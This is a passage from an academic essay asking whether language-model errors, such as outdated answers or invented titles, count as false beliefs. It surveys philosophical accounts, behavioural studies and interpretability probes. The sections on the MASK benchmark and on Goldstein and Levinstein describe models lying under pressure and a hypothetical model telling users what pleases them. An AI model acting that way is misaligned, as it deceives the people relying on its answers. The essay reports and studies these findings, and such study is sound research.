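But because the weights are frozen, such a change usually lasts only as long as the conversation. Some chatbots keep notes between conversations, but a user's notes typically help only that user. Shanahan imagined a system that makes claims about an image, checks them and adjusts its own weights so that it stops making the false ones. Chatbots don't normally retrain themselves like this during use. He was also cautious about robots. In a system called SayCan, a language model suggested actions such as finding a sponge,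 while a separate program judged whether the robot could carry them out. The model had still learned its words from text alone, which Shanahan thought was very different from how people learn and use language.

Belief can't require that corrections last. Suppose a man with severe amnesia is astonished every time someone tells him about the election, but an hour later names the former mayor again. He clearly has a false belief about who the mayor is, even though he can't retain the correction. A chatbot without web search is in a similar position if it accepts a correction but loses it when the conversation ends.

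Shanahan could reply that a believer must respond *appropriately* to evidence. If the man with amnesia read a report that a llama had won the election, he would probably doubt it. A chatbot that accepted that report as readily as the real one would be following its input without weighing evidence. This requirement seems fair, but many people also believe absurd reports, and a chatbot with web search could look for other reports about the llama.

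On Shanahan's view, the outdated answer isn't a false belief if it comes from a bare model or a simple chatbot. It would look more like one if the system could check who was mayor and generally corrected itself when it found it was wrong. But his condition is about which systems can have beliefs, not which of their answers express them. A system could meet the condition and still make up the title of Kalai's dissertation, much as someone in a library might guess a title without looking it up.

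### Belief as a pattern

In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, Schwitzgebel holds that having a belief is having enough of the relevant dispositions to act, feel and think, whatever kind of brain or other machinery is responsible. Someone who believes that plaid dungarees are hideous, for example, is disposed to say so if asked, to refuse to wear them, to feel revolted at the sight of them and to think less of a friend's taste if the friend buys a pair. Schwitzgebel compares this to being an extravert, which is being disposed to act and feel as extraverts do.

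The woman who has been abroad has a similar pattern of dispositions. If someone asked who the mayor was, she would name the former mayor. She would also address a complaint to that person, infer that the former mayor's deputy still had a job, and feel surprised to see a different name on the office door. For Schwitzgebel, surprise is one of many dispositions that belong to the belief, so a believer could lack it if the rest of the pattern was there.

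Schwitzgebel also denies that a belief needs a particular history, unless the right dispositions require it. So the woman's accidental duplicate, the counterpart of Swampman, could be wrong about the mayor on her first day of existence. The same would apply to any belief-like dispositions of a model whose randomly generated weights happened to match those of a trained model.

The dispositions can be *behavioural*, such as refusing to wear the dungarees, *cognitive*, such as drawing a conclusion, or *phenomenal*, which are dispositions to have conscious experiences such as revulsion. Schwitzgebel thinks all three matter, because when we ask what a friend believes, we also care about what she feels and silently thinks. A system with no experiences would at best be an in-between case, with only part of the pattern. This conclusion is milder than Searle's view that a state that could never become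 conscious has no content.

Because we may not be able to agree about which machines are conscious, Schwitzgebel introduces the term *belief\** for belief without the experiential part. A language model has a belief\* if it consistently gives the same answer when asked directly, and often relies on that answer when it is relevant to something else. It should rarely contradict the answer or claim not to know, and it should draw obvious conclusions from it when they matter. This pattern should be fairly stable unless the model receives new evidence.

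Schwitzgebel wrote in March 2025 that language models didn't generally meet these conditions. He had asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. It answered iron, said that iron has atomic number 27, then listed iron as 26 and concluded that the answer was cobalt. He thought models were much more consistent about common knowledge, such as Paris being the capital of France. Models have improved since then, and the consistency of a particular model has to be measured.

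The outdated answer is a good candidate for a false belief\* because the model names the former mayor when asked who runs city hall and infers that the former mayor hasn't left office. The case would be stronger if it also addressed a letter to the former mayor when a user asked it to draft a complaint. Changing its answer after reading about the election wouldn't count against the belief\*, because Schwitzgebel allows for new evidence.

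The invented title fails the test of stability if it changes each time the user asks. The model may still have some beliefs\* about Kalai, for example if it consistently treats him as a computer scientist who wrote a dissertation and makes up only the title. Davidson thought error is possible only against a background of widespread success. The model may have that background, but it doesn't follow that it believes\* any of the titles.

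Schwitzgebel also describes a robot nurse's assistant that leaves pills in a drawer one day, after which someone secretly moves them. The next day, the robot goes to the drawer, finds it empty and asks whether somebody has moved the pills. We would naturally explain this by saying that the robot thought the pills were in the drawer. The case resembles Davidson's coin example. Schwitzgebel expects that once such robots are common, people will drop the asterisk when they talk this way.

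Schwitzgebel defends his focus on dispositions by imagining that Trina believes plaid dungarees are hideous, while Jordan has all the same dispositions but very different internal machinery. If we decided that Jordan didn't strictly believe it, we would still want a word for what the two have in common, and he thinks that word would be more useful than "believe". He may be right, but a useful word for two things doesn't make them the same, just as margarine isn't butter even if shoppers often care only that both are spreads.

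### Beliefs that earn their keep

Interpretationists also do not require a system to have particular machinery in order to have beliefs. As Roskies explains the view, a creature has beliefs and desires because we can interpret it as having them. If we can predict or explain its behaviour accurately enough by ascribing them to it and assuming that it is rational, then it has them, and there is no further fact that could make the best interpretation wrong.

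Lederman and Mahowald illustrate this with someone buying a cup of coffee. We could in principle explain the purchase by describing the person's cells, but this would be vastly more complicated than saying that she wanted coffee and thought buying it was the best way to get some, and it wouldn't be accurate enough to make up for the extra complexity. Explaining what people do by their beliefs and desires is therefore justified even if physics can also explain it.

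Davidson was an interpretationist too, which makes his view of animals rather surprising. The easiest explanation for why Malcolm's dog is barking at the oak is that it thinks the cat is up there. Roskies objects that nothing in interpretationism itself justifies considering only creatures with language.

For an interpretationist, the invented title is probably not a false belief. If we say the chatbot believes that Kalai's dissertation was called "Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning", we will wrongly expect it to give the same title next time. It is better to treat the chatbot like a student who doesn't know the answer but wants to write something down. The outdated answer is different, because we can predict the model's replies to many new questions by assuming it believes the former mayor is still in office. We could also predict them by assuming that it continues text as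 people would have written it in the spring. Which explanation is better depends on how the model behaves when the two predict different behavior, for example when it has to make a plan that depends on who is mayor now.

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, argue for a much bolder conclusion, which they call the *Whole Hog Thesis*. They think ChatGPT is "a full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent—on par with humans", with beliefs, desires, plans and intentions. They start from ordinary observations. If someone asks ChatGPT for the capital of France, it understands the question and correctly answers Paris. They then argue that one mental capacity is good evidence of others:

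- Anything that reliably and correctly answers a range of questions on a topic knows things about that topic.
- Anything that knows something also believes it.
- Anything that answers questions performs actions, and anything that performs actions has intentions and goals.

Together these connections suggest that a system that answers a question about France has most of the features of a mind. Cappelen and Dever treat answering questions as strong evidence of beliefs, as a teacher does when setting a test, but don't claim that beliefs consist in answering questions. They think that anyone who accepts that Claude answered a question about the capital of Spain, but denies that it knows the capital, makes its success look like an unexplained fluke.

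*Are language models rational?* considers a similar argument from knowledge to belief and finds it too simple, because something can carry information about the world without having beliefs. Dennett and Haugeland's automated encyclopedia would also correctly name the capital of France, and we could explain its success by saying that its authors knew the answer. Cappelen and Dever would probably deny that the encyclopedia understands the question, so the disagreement is again about their first observation.

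Inferring belief from knowledge can't directly establish a false belief, because we can only know what is true. But it can help with the outdated answer. Suppose the company released the model in the summer, before the election. The model then answered questions about the mayor correctly, so on Cappelen and Dever's view it presumably knew who was mayor and therefore believed it. The election changed nothing inside the model. If the state was a belief in the summer, it is hard to see why it would have stopped being one in the autumn just because it had become false.

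No similar argument works for the invented title, because the model never answered that question correctly. Cappelen and Dever do discuss made-up answers. They asked ChatGPT 3.5 for the world record for crossing the English Channel on foot, and it said that Dave Yeates had done it in 1975 in about 5 hours and 2 minutes. When they then asked whether anyone could cross on foot, it said this was impossible. A sceptic might conclude that a system that contradicts itself so readily has no beliefs.

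Cappelen and Dever reply that eight-year-olds contradict themselves and make things up too, and nobody thinks they have no beliefs. They also point out that a wrong answer is still an answer. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a few absurd answers show that a system has no mind. But an eight-year-old who makes something up usually doesn't believe it, so the comparison doesn't suggest that ChatGPT believed in Dave Yeates's walk, or that a chatbot believes the title it invents for Kalai's dissertation.

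### Does this make belief too cheap?

A common objection to these less demanding views is that they credit too many things with beliefs. Ned Block imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply to every possible conversation and looks up the next one. If we went only by its conversation, we would interpret it as a believer, but most people think it has no beliefs. An interpretationist can accept that the machine has beliefs, or can add a requirement about its internal workings. David Lewis, for example, wanted to work out a person's beliefs from all the physical facts about them, whereas Davidson's interpreter uses only the person's behaviour. Others, including Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein, have proposed conditions that a model's internal states must meet to count as beliefs.

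Cappelen and Dever instead treat behaviour as evidence of a mind, so for them an imaginary machine that behaves like us without having a mind shows only that the evidence can mislead. If we find Jones standing over a corpse with a knife, we can reasonably conclude that he is the murderer, although he might be innocent. They also say that people are excellent at detecting minds and that, if pressed, they would put our accuracy well above 99%. They don't think the early chatbot ELIZA, which mostly turned its users' remarks into questions, is much of an exception. A company vice-president once mistook it for a person, but he called the conversation ridiculous after only four of its sentences.

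This record is less impressive than it looks, because it comes mostly from people, animals and household objects. Until recently, almost everything that could hold a long conversation was a person, so our accuracy with people tells us little about whether we would recognise a fluent talker without a mind. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) accepts that people's judgements about chatbots reflect anthropomorphising assumptions. Detectives can check whether suspects like Jones are usually guilty, for instance by finding fingerprints, but we have no agreed way to check whether a chatbot has a mind. We therefore can't count our judgements about chatbots as successes or failures.

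Chalmers avoids the dispute by using less demanding terms. He suggests that a thermostat may not have beliefs in the ordinary sense, but it plausibly represents that the temperature is 60 degrees and has the goal of making it 70. He calls these *generalized propositional attitudes*, which don't require a mind. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, he describes the chatbots we talk to as having *quasi-beliefs*. A system has a quasi-belief if we can interpret its behaviour as that of something with the corresponding belief. He leaves open whether the system also has a real belief.

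Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that even ELIZA could have a quasi-desire to know more about the person it was talking to, although the difference between ELIZA and a language model doesn't seem to be only one of degree. Chalmers could reply that such terms are meant to be undemanding, and that very few quasi-beliefs would help us predict what ELIZA did next. But Congdon also thinks we will eventually have to decide whether a system has a belief or only a quasi-belief, and this objection is harder to answer. Researchers can use the term "quasi-belief" to describe a model's mistakes without first settling what a mind is, but that leaves open whether the model was mistaken in the way the woman who has been abroad is.

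We also need to ask who has a quasi-belief. Chalmers thinks that when we talk to a chatbot, we are talking to a virtual entity tied to the memory of a particular conversation, rather than to the model or the computer it runs on. If he is right, the outdated answer involves many of these entities, all with the same false quasi-belief because they share the same weights. Three titles from three separate conversations would come from three different entities, so none need have contradicted itself. An entity might have a false quasi-belief for as long as its conversation lasted if it repeated its title when the user asked again and relied on it when writing a summary or a citation, but not if it gave a new title each time.

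## Do language models behave as if they held beliefs?

On both Schwitzgebel's and the interpretationist's accounts of belief, a chatbot has beliefs only if its behaviour is stable enough. Sceptics often point out that a chatbot's answer can change when someone rewords the question. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that language models have internal states that represent the world. But beliefs also have to guide what a system does, and a state that leads to opposite answers under different wordings does little to guide behaviour. Goldstein and Levinstein call this instability "potentially the most serious threat" to the idea that models have beliefs and desires.

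They suggest two replies. Perhaps each conversation produces a separate agent, so the one playing chess today wants to win and has no interest in the poetry another wrote yesterday. Or perhaps a single agent with a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, tells different people different things while its beliefs stay the same. Its changing answers would then be evidence of lying. The first reply works only if behaviour is steady within a conversation. The second makes it hard to find out what a model believes, because any answer might be given only to please someone.

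Goldstein and Levinstein also consider coding agents, which carry out long, planned work. It is natural to explain this work by saying that the agents have beliefs about the code, but their goals come from the user's instructions, and a typical session starts with no memory of earlier sessions. Goldstein and Levinstein leave the question open and ask for more research into how stable models' answers are.

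### One number for sixteen answers

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) ask whether a single number, which they interpret as a degree of belief, can predict a model's answers to many different questions about the same case.

They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three settings. In the medical setting, the model reads a patient's profile, and the unknown is whether the patient has chronic kidney disease. The second setting is the game Werewolf, in which players try to work out which of them are secretly werewolves. The model reads what one innocent player has seen so far, and the unknown is whether a particular other player is a werewolf. The third uses social-science experiments, and the unknown is whether the average result was higher in one condition than in the other.

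For each case, Smolin and Wilder used 16 separate prompts. Three ask how likely the unknown is, for example as a number between 0 and 1. The other 13 ask for a decision, such as whether to screen the patient. One of these leaves the standard up to the model, and the other twelve state it in one of three ways:

- Screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 33.3%.
- Treat missing a sick patient as twice as costly as screening a healthy one.
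- Accept or decline a bet that gains 2 points if the patient is ill and loses 1 point otherwise.

These are the same decision for anyone who only wants the best average result. A bet that gains *r* points or loses 1 is worth taking when the probability of winning is above 1/(*r* + 1). Smolin and Wilder set *r* at 2, 4, 9 and 19, which gives thresholds of 33.3%, 20%, 10% and 5%.

They then assume that a model's answers about each case depend on a hidden number, *z*, between 0 and 1. They can't observe *z* directly, so they infer it from the answers. They also assume that once *z* is known, knowing one answer doesn't help predict the others, so *z* has to account for everything the answers have in common.

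The most important assumption is *monotonicity*. As *z* rises, the model must become more likely to screen the patient, and never less. Without a restriction like this the test would be empty, because a single number with enough decimal places could encode any set of 16 answers. For a yes-or-no decision, the formula is:

log-odds of "yes" = *a* + *b* × log-odds of *z*, where *b* is greater than 0

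(A probability of 60% corresponds to odds of 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and the log-odds are the logarithm of the odds.) The values of *a* and *b* can differ between prompts but not between patients. A large *b* means that the model switches sharply from "no" to "yes" at some value of *z*, and a small *b* means that its decisions are noisy. Smolin and Wilder set the scale by assuming that the probability the model gives when asked for a number equals *z* on average.

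They fitted these values on some of the cases and tested them on others. For each new patient, they inferred *z* from the three answers about likelihood and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then did the reverse. The score for a decision is how often the prediction gave a higher chance of screening to a patient the model chose to screen than to one it didn't. Guessing would score 0.5. The most capable models scored between about 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions accounted for 60% to 90% of the variation in their answers. Weaker models scored much lower. Adding a second hidden number or allowing a more flexible curve made almost no difference.

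These scores leave out cases in which a model failed to give a usable answer to all 16 prompts. This hardly affects the strongest models, but it removes more than a third of the Werewolf cases for Llama 3.1 70B, an older model.

Smolin and Wilder tested whether their formula captured more than each model's habits with each prompt. They fitted it without one of the three ways of stating the standard, such as the bets, and then predicted the answers to the one they had left out. They also fitted it on two settings and tested it on the third, and finally held out both a setting and a way of stating the standard. The predictions remained highly accurate for the most capable models but became much worse for weaker ones. This is the strongest part of the study, because if a model had only unrelated habits, we would have little reason to expect its kidney-disease answers to help predict its bets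 about werewolves.

The scores measure whether a model's answers agree with each other, not whether they are true. A model that was badly wrong about kidney disease could score perfectly if it was wrong in the same way on every prompt. A degree of belief also isn't false in the way an ordinary belief is. A forecaster who gives a 60% chance of rain hasn't necessarily made a mistake if the day stays dry. So a wrong answer would begin to look like a false belief only if *z* were near 0 or 1.

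The outdated answer could be a case of this kind. If *z* was close to 1 for the claim that the former mayor is still in office, the model would state a high probability for it and accept bets on it even at poor odds. To test the invented title, we could ask a model in a new conversation how likely it is that Kalai's dissertation was called "Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning", and whether it would bet on this at even odds. If it declined the bet, its answers would suggest that it had produced a title it didn't believe was correct. Smolin and Wilder didn't test cases like these.

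### Sixty per cent, but no bet

Suppose a model outputs a 60% probability that a player called Jamie is a werewolf, then declines a bet that gains 2 points if Jamie is one and loses 1 point if not. The bet would gain 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.8 points on average, so declining it seems to contradict the model's estimate.

We can't tell from one refusal whether the model lacks a degree of belief or is reluctant to bet. It might usually decline this bet when *z* is below 70% and usually accept when *z* is above 70%. With *b* set at 4, the formula predicts that it would accept about 15% of the time when *z* is 60% and about 90% of the time at 80%. Its bets would then depend on the same number as its other answers, even though it wouldn't be following the odds it was given. If it accepted at 40%, declined at 60% and accepted at 80%, no threshold would explain its behaviour.

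Smolin and Wilder estimated these thresholds and found that weaker models often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision framed differently. They note that this could be risk aversion, which isn't necessarily irrational. The difference largely disappeared in the strongest model they show, GPT-5.6 Terra. They conclude that even a weaker model can usefully be described as having degrees of belief, although it may not hold them as probabilities.

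For the best models, the single stated probability had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. So just asking a strong model how likely something is would give us most of the information this method provides.

### "It is raining, but I don't believe it"

If a model's sentences expressed beliefs, we might expect it to treat a sentence as odd when the speaker asserts something and then denies believing it. The philosopher G. E. Moore noticed that it is absurd to say "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is", even though this could be true. The usual explanation is that the speaker presents herself as believing that it is raining by asserting it, and then denies that she believes it.

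In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested how 12 models judge Moore's sentences. They had an imaginary speaker make 200 statements, such as "The side gate is closed", and add "but I don't believe that" (Moore's sentence), "but that's okay" (harmless) or "but it isn't" (a contradiction). Overall, the models accepted the harmless sentences most often, Moore's sentences less often and the contradictions least often, which is the same order in which people rank them.

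The models responded to more than a familiar string of words. Rewording Moore's sentences didn't make any family of models accept them more often. But when Robin was a pupil who read "The side gate is closed" aloud from a worksheet and then added her own comment, acceptance rose by 40 percentage points on average, or 53 when the models reasoned before answering. The models were right to accept the sentences more often here, because reading words aloud doesn't commit Robin to believing them. The classroom setting raised acceptance of the harmless sentences by much less.

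Zheng and colleagues then tested whether the models reach these judgements by thinking about what Robin believes. They described 12 situations and asked how likely Robin was to say various things in each. Separately, they told the models what she had said and asked which situations she was likely to be in. In one situation, Robin has checked that a glass skywalk is safe, but a feeling makes her believe it isn't. Most of the models ruled out her saying "The skywalk is safe, but I don't believe it is" in this kind of situation. Yet when told she had said such a sentence, many of the same models counted this situation as likely. Mismatches like this became more common when the models reasoned before answering.

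The models mostly relied on a rule in their written reasoning. In 70% of the reasoning traces for the sentence without context, they rejected it by naming Moore's paradox or stating that sincere assertion implies belief. In the traces, the models never worked out what Robin could assert from her evidence and beliefs. Zheng and colleagues warn that written reasoning may not reflect how a model reached its answer. They used only short English sentences built from templates, and larger commercial models might do better.

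The beliefs in this study are Robin's, so it isn't direct evidence of whether the models have any. But it weakens one argument that they do. The argument is that a chatbot might seem sincere because it hardly ever gives the outdated answer and then adds that it doesn't believe that answer. If models have learned that such sentences are odd, as a student learns a rule of grammar, they would avoid them whether or not they believed what they said.

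### Telling a lie from a mistake

A person who says something false may be mistaken or lying, depending on what she believes. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, try to draw the same distinction for language models. They argue that many tests of a model's honesty measure only its accuracy.

MASK first gives the model a reason to say something false, and then asks about the same fact neutrally. One of its statements is that the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5% (it was 11.4%). Suppose a user asks for a press release that would be more impressive if the rate were lower, and the model writes that it was under 5%. The researchers also ask about the rate three times without any pressure, and for yes-or-no statements like this one they add two indirect questions to check that the model's answers are consistent. They count the press release as a lie if the model consistently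 answers that the rate was above 5%, and count the model as mistaken if it consistently answers that the rate was below 5%. If its neutral answers conflict, they record that it has "no belief" and don't count the press release as a lie.

In early 2025, ten well-known models lied at rates ranging from 27% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. Across a wider set, models trained with more computing power answered more accurately when asked neutrally but weren't more honest under pressure. Newer models have replaced all of these, so the method is now more interesting than the scores.

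Ren and colleagues accept that a model without beliefs can't lie, on the standard definition of lying. For their purposes, a belief is whatever the model says consistently when nobody pressures it to say something else. This assumes that a neutral question reveals what the model thinks. If Goldstein and Levinstein's second reply is right, and a model always tries to please its user, the neutral answer may be just as insincere as an answer given under pressure. Ren and colleagues also design their scenarios so that a false answer could plausibly deceive someone, but they don't test whether the model intends to mislead anyone.

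MASK includes a check on its verdicts. After GPT-4o had answered under pressure, the researchers asked it whether it had lied, in a way meant to take it out of any role it was playing. Its reports agreed with MASK's verdicts in 84% of the clear cases. This is some evidence that the verdicts aren't arbitrary, but the reports come from the same system, so someone who doubts that its neutral answers express beliefs has the same reason to doubt the reports.

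Under MASK's definition, a chatbot that makes up a new dissertation title each time has no belief about the title, so it is neither lying nor mistaken. The outdated answer would count as a mistaken belief because it stays the same, but so would the automated encyclopedia's misprinted date for Napoleon's death. Smolin and Wilder's test is harder for the encyclopedia to pass, because it cannot decide whether to bet on the date.

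### Whose belief would it be?

Even if a chatbot's answers fit together well enough for us to speak of a belief, it isn't obvious what holds it. It could be the trained network, which is used in millions of conversations, or only the network as it runs in one conversation. It could also be a character the network is playing.

Beckmann and Butlin (2026) review these options in *Where is the Mind?* They reject the idea that the believer is a piece of hardware, because one conversation may move between machines in different cities, and one machine may handle many conversations at once. The network itself behaves so differently across conversations that it is hard to attribute one coherent set of beliefs to it.

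Smolin and Wilder offer a way to measure how far beliefs belong to the network or to a conversation. They asked two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, to reason about a case without stating a probability. They collected five separate pieces of reasoning for each of 30 cases in every setting, then continued from each piece five times, asking for a probability each time. About half of the variation in a model's answers to the same case depended on which piece of reasoning they followed, whereas none should have if the belief belonged entirely to the network. For example, one piece of reasoning might lead the model to suspect Jamie, while another might lead it to clear him.

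In a second version of the test, Smolin and Wilder used answers that followed one piece of reasoning to predict answers that followed another. The predictions were usually still better than chance, but they were generally more accurate when both sets followed the same reasoning. So the network seems to give its conversations a shared starting point, which each can move away from. The outdated answer is consistent with this, because every conversation starts with the former mayor in office, whatever a user adds later.

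But the test doesn't show that a conversation has beliefs. Five people who read the same argument about Jamie would probably give more similar estimates than people who read different arguments, but those five wouldn't form a single mind. The philosopher Jonathan Birch goes further and doubts that anything in a conversation lasts long enough to have beliefs. In his view, the transcript and the shared weights that process it are almost all that connects one step of a conversation to the next.

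Beckmann and Butlin reply that a model stores the results of its earlier processing and draws on them for each new token, as well as rereading the transcript. They tested this on a conversation in which a model had come to describe itself as a conscious being. Asked ten times who it was, the model called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time. They then altered the stored results but left the transcript unchanged, and it called itself a "language model" all ten times. This shows that the stored results affect the model's answers, but normally the transcript and the weights determine those results. Birch could say that storing them just avoids having to process the transcript again.

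Chalmers thinks the entity we talk to when we use a language model is tied to a conversation, but Beckmann and Butlin argue that it could be something smaller. If a chatbot starts as a helpful assistant and gradually turns into a character that claims to be conscious, two minds may have taken part in one conversation. Or the same character may be one mind wherever it appears. Beckmann and Butlin admit the evidence for sharply separate characters is still limited.

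Some of the characters a model plays are poor candidates for having beliefs. If a user asks a chatbot to speak as Charles Darwin, it may say that it has never heard of DNA. This is false of the chatbot, which can explain DNA as soon as the role-play ends. Beckmann and Butlin distinguish shallow roles like this one from deeper changes of character, which also affect how the model reasons about other things. We don't attribute a false belief to an actor because of a line in a play, and it seems right to treat the chatbot's Darwin the same way. In less obvious cases, we could use Smolin and Wilder's method to check whether the character's bets and plans agree with what it says.

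### What a sceptic can accept

Smolin and Wilder say that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that models have beliefs. They tested only single decisions about yes-or-no questions, a small part of what people use models for. They also leave open whether a belief needs a particular kind of internal state.

A hospital computer could calculate each patient's risk of kidney disease from their age and medical history, then follow a programmer's rules for when to screen the patient and which bets to accept. That one number would predict every decision it made, so the computer would do better on the kidney-disease test than any language model. But hardly anyone would say the computer believed a patient was ill.

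The hospital computer differs from a language model in important ways. Its programmer chose the number and connected the decisions to it, whereas nobody designed a language model to work this way. The hospital computer also can't produce statements about werewolves. These differences make the models' consistency more impressive, and an interpretationist might say that this wide range of successful predictions is all there is to having beliefs. Searle would presumably answer that making a calculator more versatile doesn't give it beliefs.

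But a sceptic who accepts the results can no longer argue that a model's answers are too unstable to express beliefs, at least for the strongest models and for questions like these. The sceptic can still make that argument about the invented title. To deny that the outdated answer expresses a belief, the sceptic needs a different reason, such as the model's lack of consciousness or of any content of its own.

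## Can a false belief be told from a guess by looking inside a model?

A chatbot's answer looks the same on the screen whether the model had stored it or made it up on the spot. But researchers can also examine the network that produced the answer. They can read every number in it, change some of them and ask the question again from exactly the same starting point, which nobody can do with a person. Herrmann and Levinstein (2025), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, argue that this makes up for how little a model's behaviour reveals. (One of their complaints about behaviour is that nobody can really pay a model for winning a bet, although Smolin and Wilder later learned a good deal from imaginary bets.)

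Herrmann and Levinstein ask whether a model internally marks some sentences as true and others as false, and uses those marks to determine its output. They don't claim that any model does. They think that if none does, it probably isn't very useful to say that models have beliefs.

### What the mark would have to be like

They set four requirements, and a state can meet each more or less well. *Accuracy* means the mark usually agrees with the facts on questions the model ought to get right, such as whether Paris is the capital of France. *Coherence* means the mark treats equivalent sentences alike. "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "The dog is to the left of the cup" should get the same mark, and "Paris is not in France" should get the opposite mark from "Paris is in France". It should also work for combinations, such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author".

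*Uniformity* means that researchers can read the mark the same way whatever the subject. If a pattern of activity meant "true" for sentences about cities but "false" for sentences about numbers, they would have to work out a new code for every topic. The hospital computer that calculates each patient's risk of kidney disease would do badly on uniformity, because its number is only about that risk.

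*Use* means that the mark affects the output in the way a belief would. Suppose a model recommends an umbrella to someone who wants to stay dry, but stops doing so when researchers change its mark for "umbrellas help keep people dry" from true to false. The model was probably using the mark. Herrmann and Levinstein think this requirement is hard to test in general, because what a believer does also depends on its goals. For example, a liar benefits from true beliefs as much as an honest person does, but says different things.

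### Looking for errors with an accurate instrument

The accuracy requirement leaves room for false beliefs because it applies to the mark's overall record on well-chosen questions, not to every sentence. Herrmann and Levinstein compare this to Davidson's account of how we interpret someone whose language we don't know. We start by assuming she is right about obvious things, such as whether it is raining. Once we have learned her word for rain this way, we can notice when she wrongly says it is raining. Similarly, researchers could use easy questions to find a model's mark for truth, then check how the model marks "The former mayor is still in office".

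Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring only that a model's beliefs be reasonable given its training text. If someone filled that text with lies, like the demon Descartes imagined, the model's conclusions would be false but reasonable. The outdated answer is a mild version of this. They prefer accuracy because it is easier to check what is true than what someone should conclude from reading most of the internet. They also think that true beliefs, if models have them, should help explain why models succeed. These reasons are mainly practical and don't show that a thoroughly deceived model would have no beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that reasonableness might be the better standard for models trained on specially selected text.

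A more serious difficulty is that settled facts share properties other than truth. For example, most Westerners believe them, and anyone can easily check them online. On the easy questions, a mark for one of these properties would look just like a mark for truth. So if the model marks "The former mayor is still in office" positively, the mark may only reflect that many news reports agree with the sentence.

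### Training a truth probe

To look for such a mark, researchers usually train a *probe*, a simple classifier that receives some of the network's internal activity but not the sentence itself. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, trained one for Llama 3.3 70B, a model from Meta, with 200 multiple-choice questions about general knowledge. They gave the model true and false answers to these questions and recorded its activity at the last token, partway through the network. This activity is a long list of numbers, *h*₁, *h*₂ and so on. The probe multiplies each by a weight and adds up the results:

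log-odds of "true" = *b* + *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + …

Training adjusts *b* and the weights until the total is high for true answers and low for false ones. Researchers then test the probe on sentences it wasn't trained on. If it classifies them accurately, the model's activity contains information that correlates with truth, but the model may not use that information.

Early probes did poorly on negated sentences. In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell reported probes that were highly accurate on a set of sentences without negations, such as "Paris is the capital of France" and "Penguins can fly". When Levinstein and Herrmann added sentences such as "Penguins cannot fly", accuracy on a set of common facts dropped from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, about what guessing would achieve. Giving the probes some training on other negated sentences didn't solve the problem. Another method, based on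 coherence instead of accuracy, also failed when they rephrased sentences with negations.

Later research has dealt with much of this. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, describe work by Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark, who found a clear separation between true and false statements in sufficiently large models and could change how a model treated a statement by altering its activity. Lennart Bürger and colleagues concluded that models track truth along two directions, and that one of these is sensitive to whether the sentence is negated. A simplified example with one number for each direction shows why this matters:

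| Sentence | First number | Second number | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penguins are birds (true) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Penguins can fly (false) | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Penguins cannot fly (true) | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Penguins are not birds (false) | −1 | 1 | 0 |

A probe trained only on the first two sentences could succeed by adding the numbers, but the sum doesn't help with the other two. A probe trained on all four would learn to ignore the second number. This probably explains part of the early failure, but it doesn't explain why some training on negated sentences helped so little.

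Slocum and colleagues checked that their probe also worked on other sets of simple true and false statements. So by 2025 researchers could often use probes to identify which simple statements a model would treat as true. Friedman and Duede still see no consensus about whether models have beliefs, partly because it is unclear how much models use what the probes detect.

### Was the state wrong, or only the answer?

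Even if a probe works, it doesn't tell us whether a particular wrong answer came from a wrong internal state. Millière and Buckner describe a way to investigate this, which builds on work by the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. Their example is whether a model represents the subject of a sentence as singular or plural. Suppose a model continues "The key to the cabinets" with "are" instead of "is". The test would go roughly like this:

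1. Train a probe on other sentences to read from the model's activity whether the subject is singular or plural.
2. Remove this information from the activity and leave the rest alone. If the model then makes mistakes with verbs that it used to get right, it was relying on the information.
3. Check what the probe reads when the model wrongly continues with "are". If it reads "plural", the state has the wrong value.
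4. Change the state to "singular" and run the model again. If it now continues with "is", the wrong value probably caused the wrong verb.

If the probe instead read "singular" when the model produced "are", the mistake would have happened at a later stage.

But the test can't show by itself that the state *misrepresented* anything. Someone could argue that the state is supposed to track the noun nearest the verb. That noun, "cabinets", is plural, so the state would be correct, and the model's mistake would be using it to choose the verb. All four steps of the test would still give the same results. To call the state wrong, we first need a theory of its function, such as one based on a history of learning. Millière and Buckner therefore treat the test as evidence of misrepresentation only for someone who already has such a theory.

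To apply the test to the mayor, researchers would have to find the internal state that leads to the former mayor's name and replace it. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar experiment on a correct answer. The researchers studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, by breaking its activity into *features*, patterns that researchers can often label with a concept. When the model completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", features for Texas were active at an intermediate step. When the researchers suppressed these and activated features for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

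If replacing the former mayor's features with another politician's made the model name that politician, address complaints to them and infer that they had won the last election, a single state would be responsible for all the outdated answers. That would be good evidence of something like a belief about who is mayor. But the state could still be about what the newspapers said in the spring, because the replacement would have the same effects in either case.

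### A familiar name and an unknown answer

The invented title may have no such state behind it. Lindsey and colleagues studied how a model decides whether to answer. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", without presenting them as a user's question, and it continued with "Pickleball". When a user asked which sport Batkin plays, the model apologised and said it couldn't find a record of him. Post-training had taught it not to make up an answer when a user asks a question.

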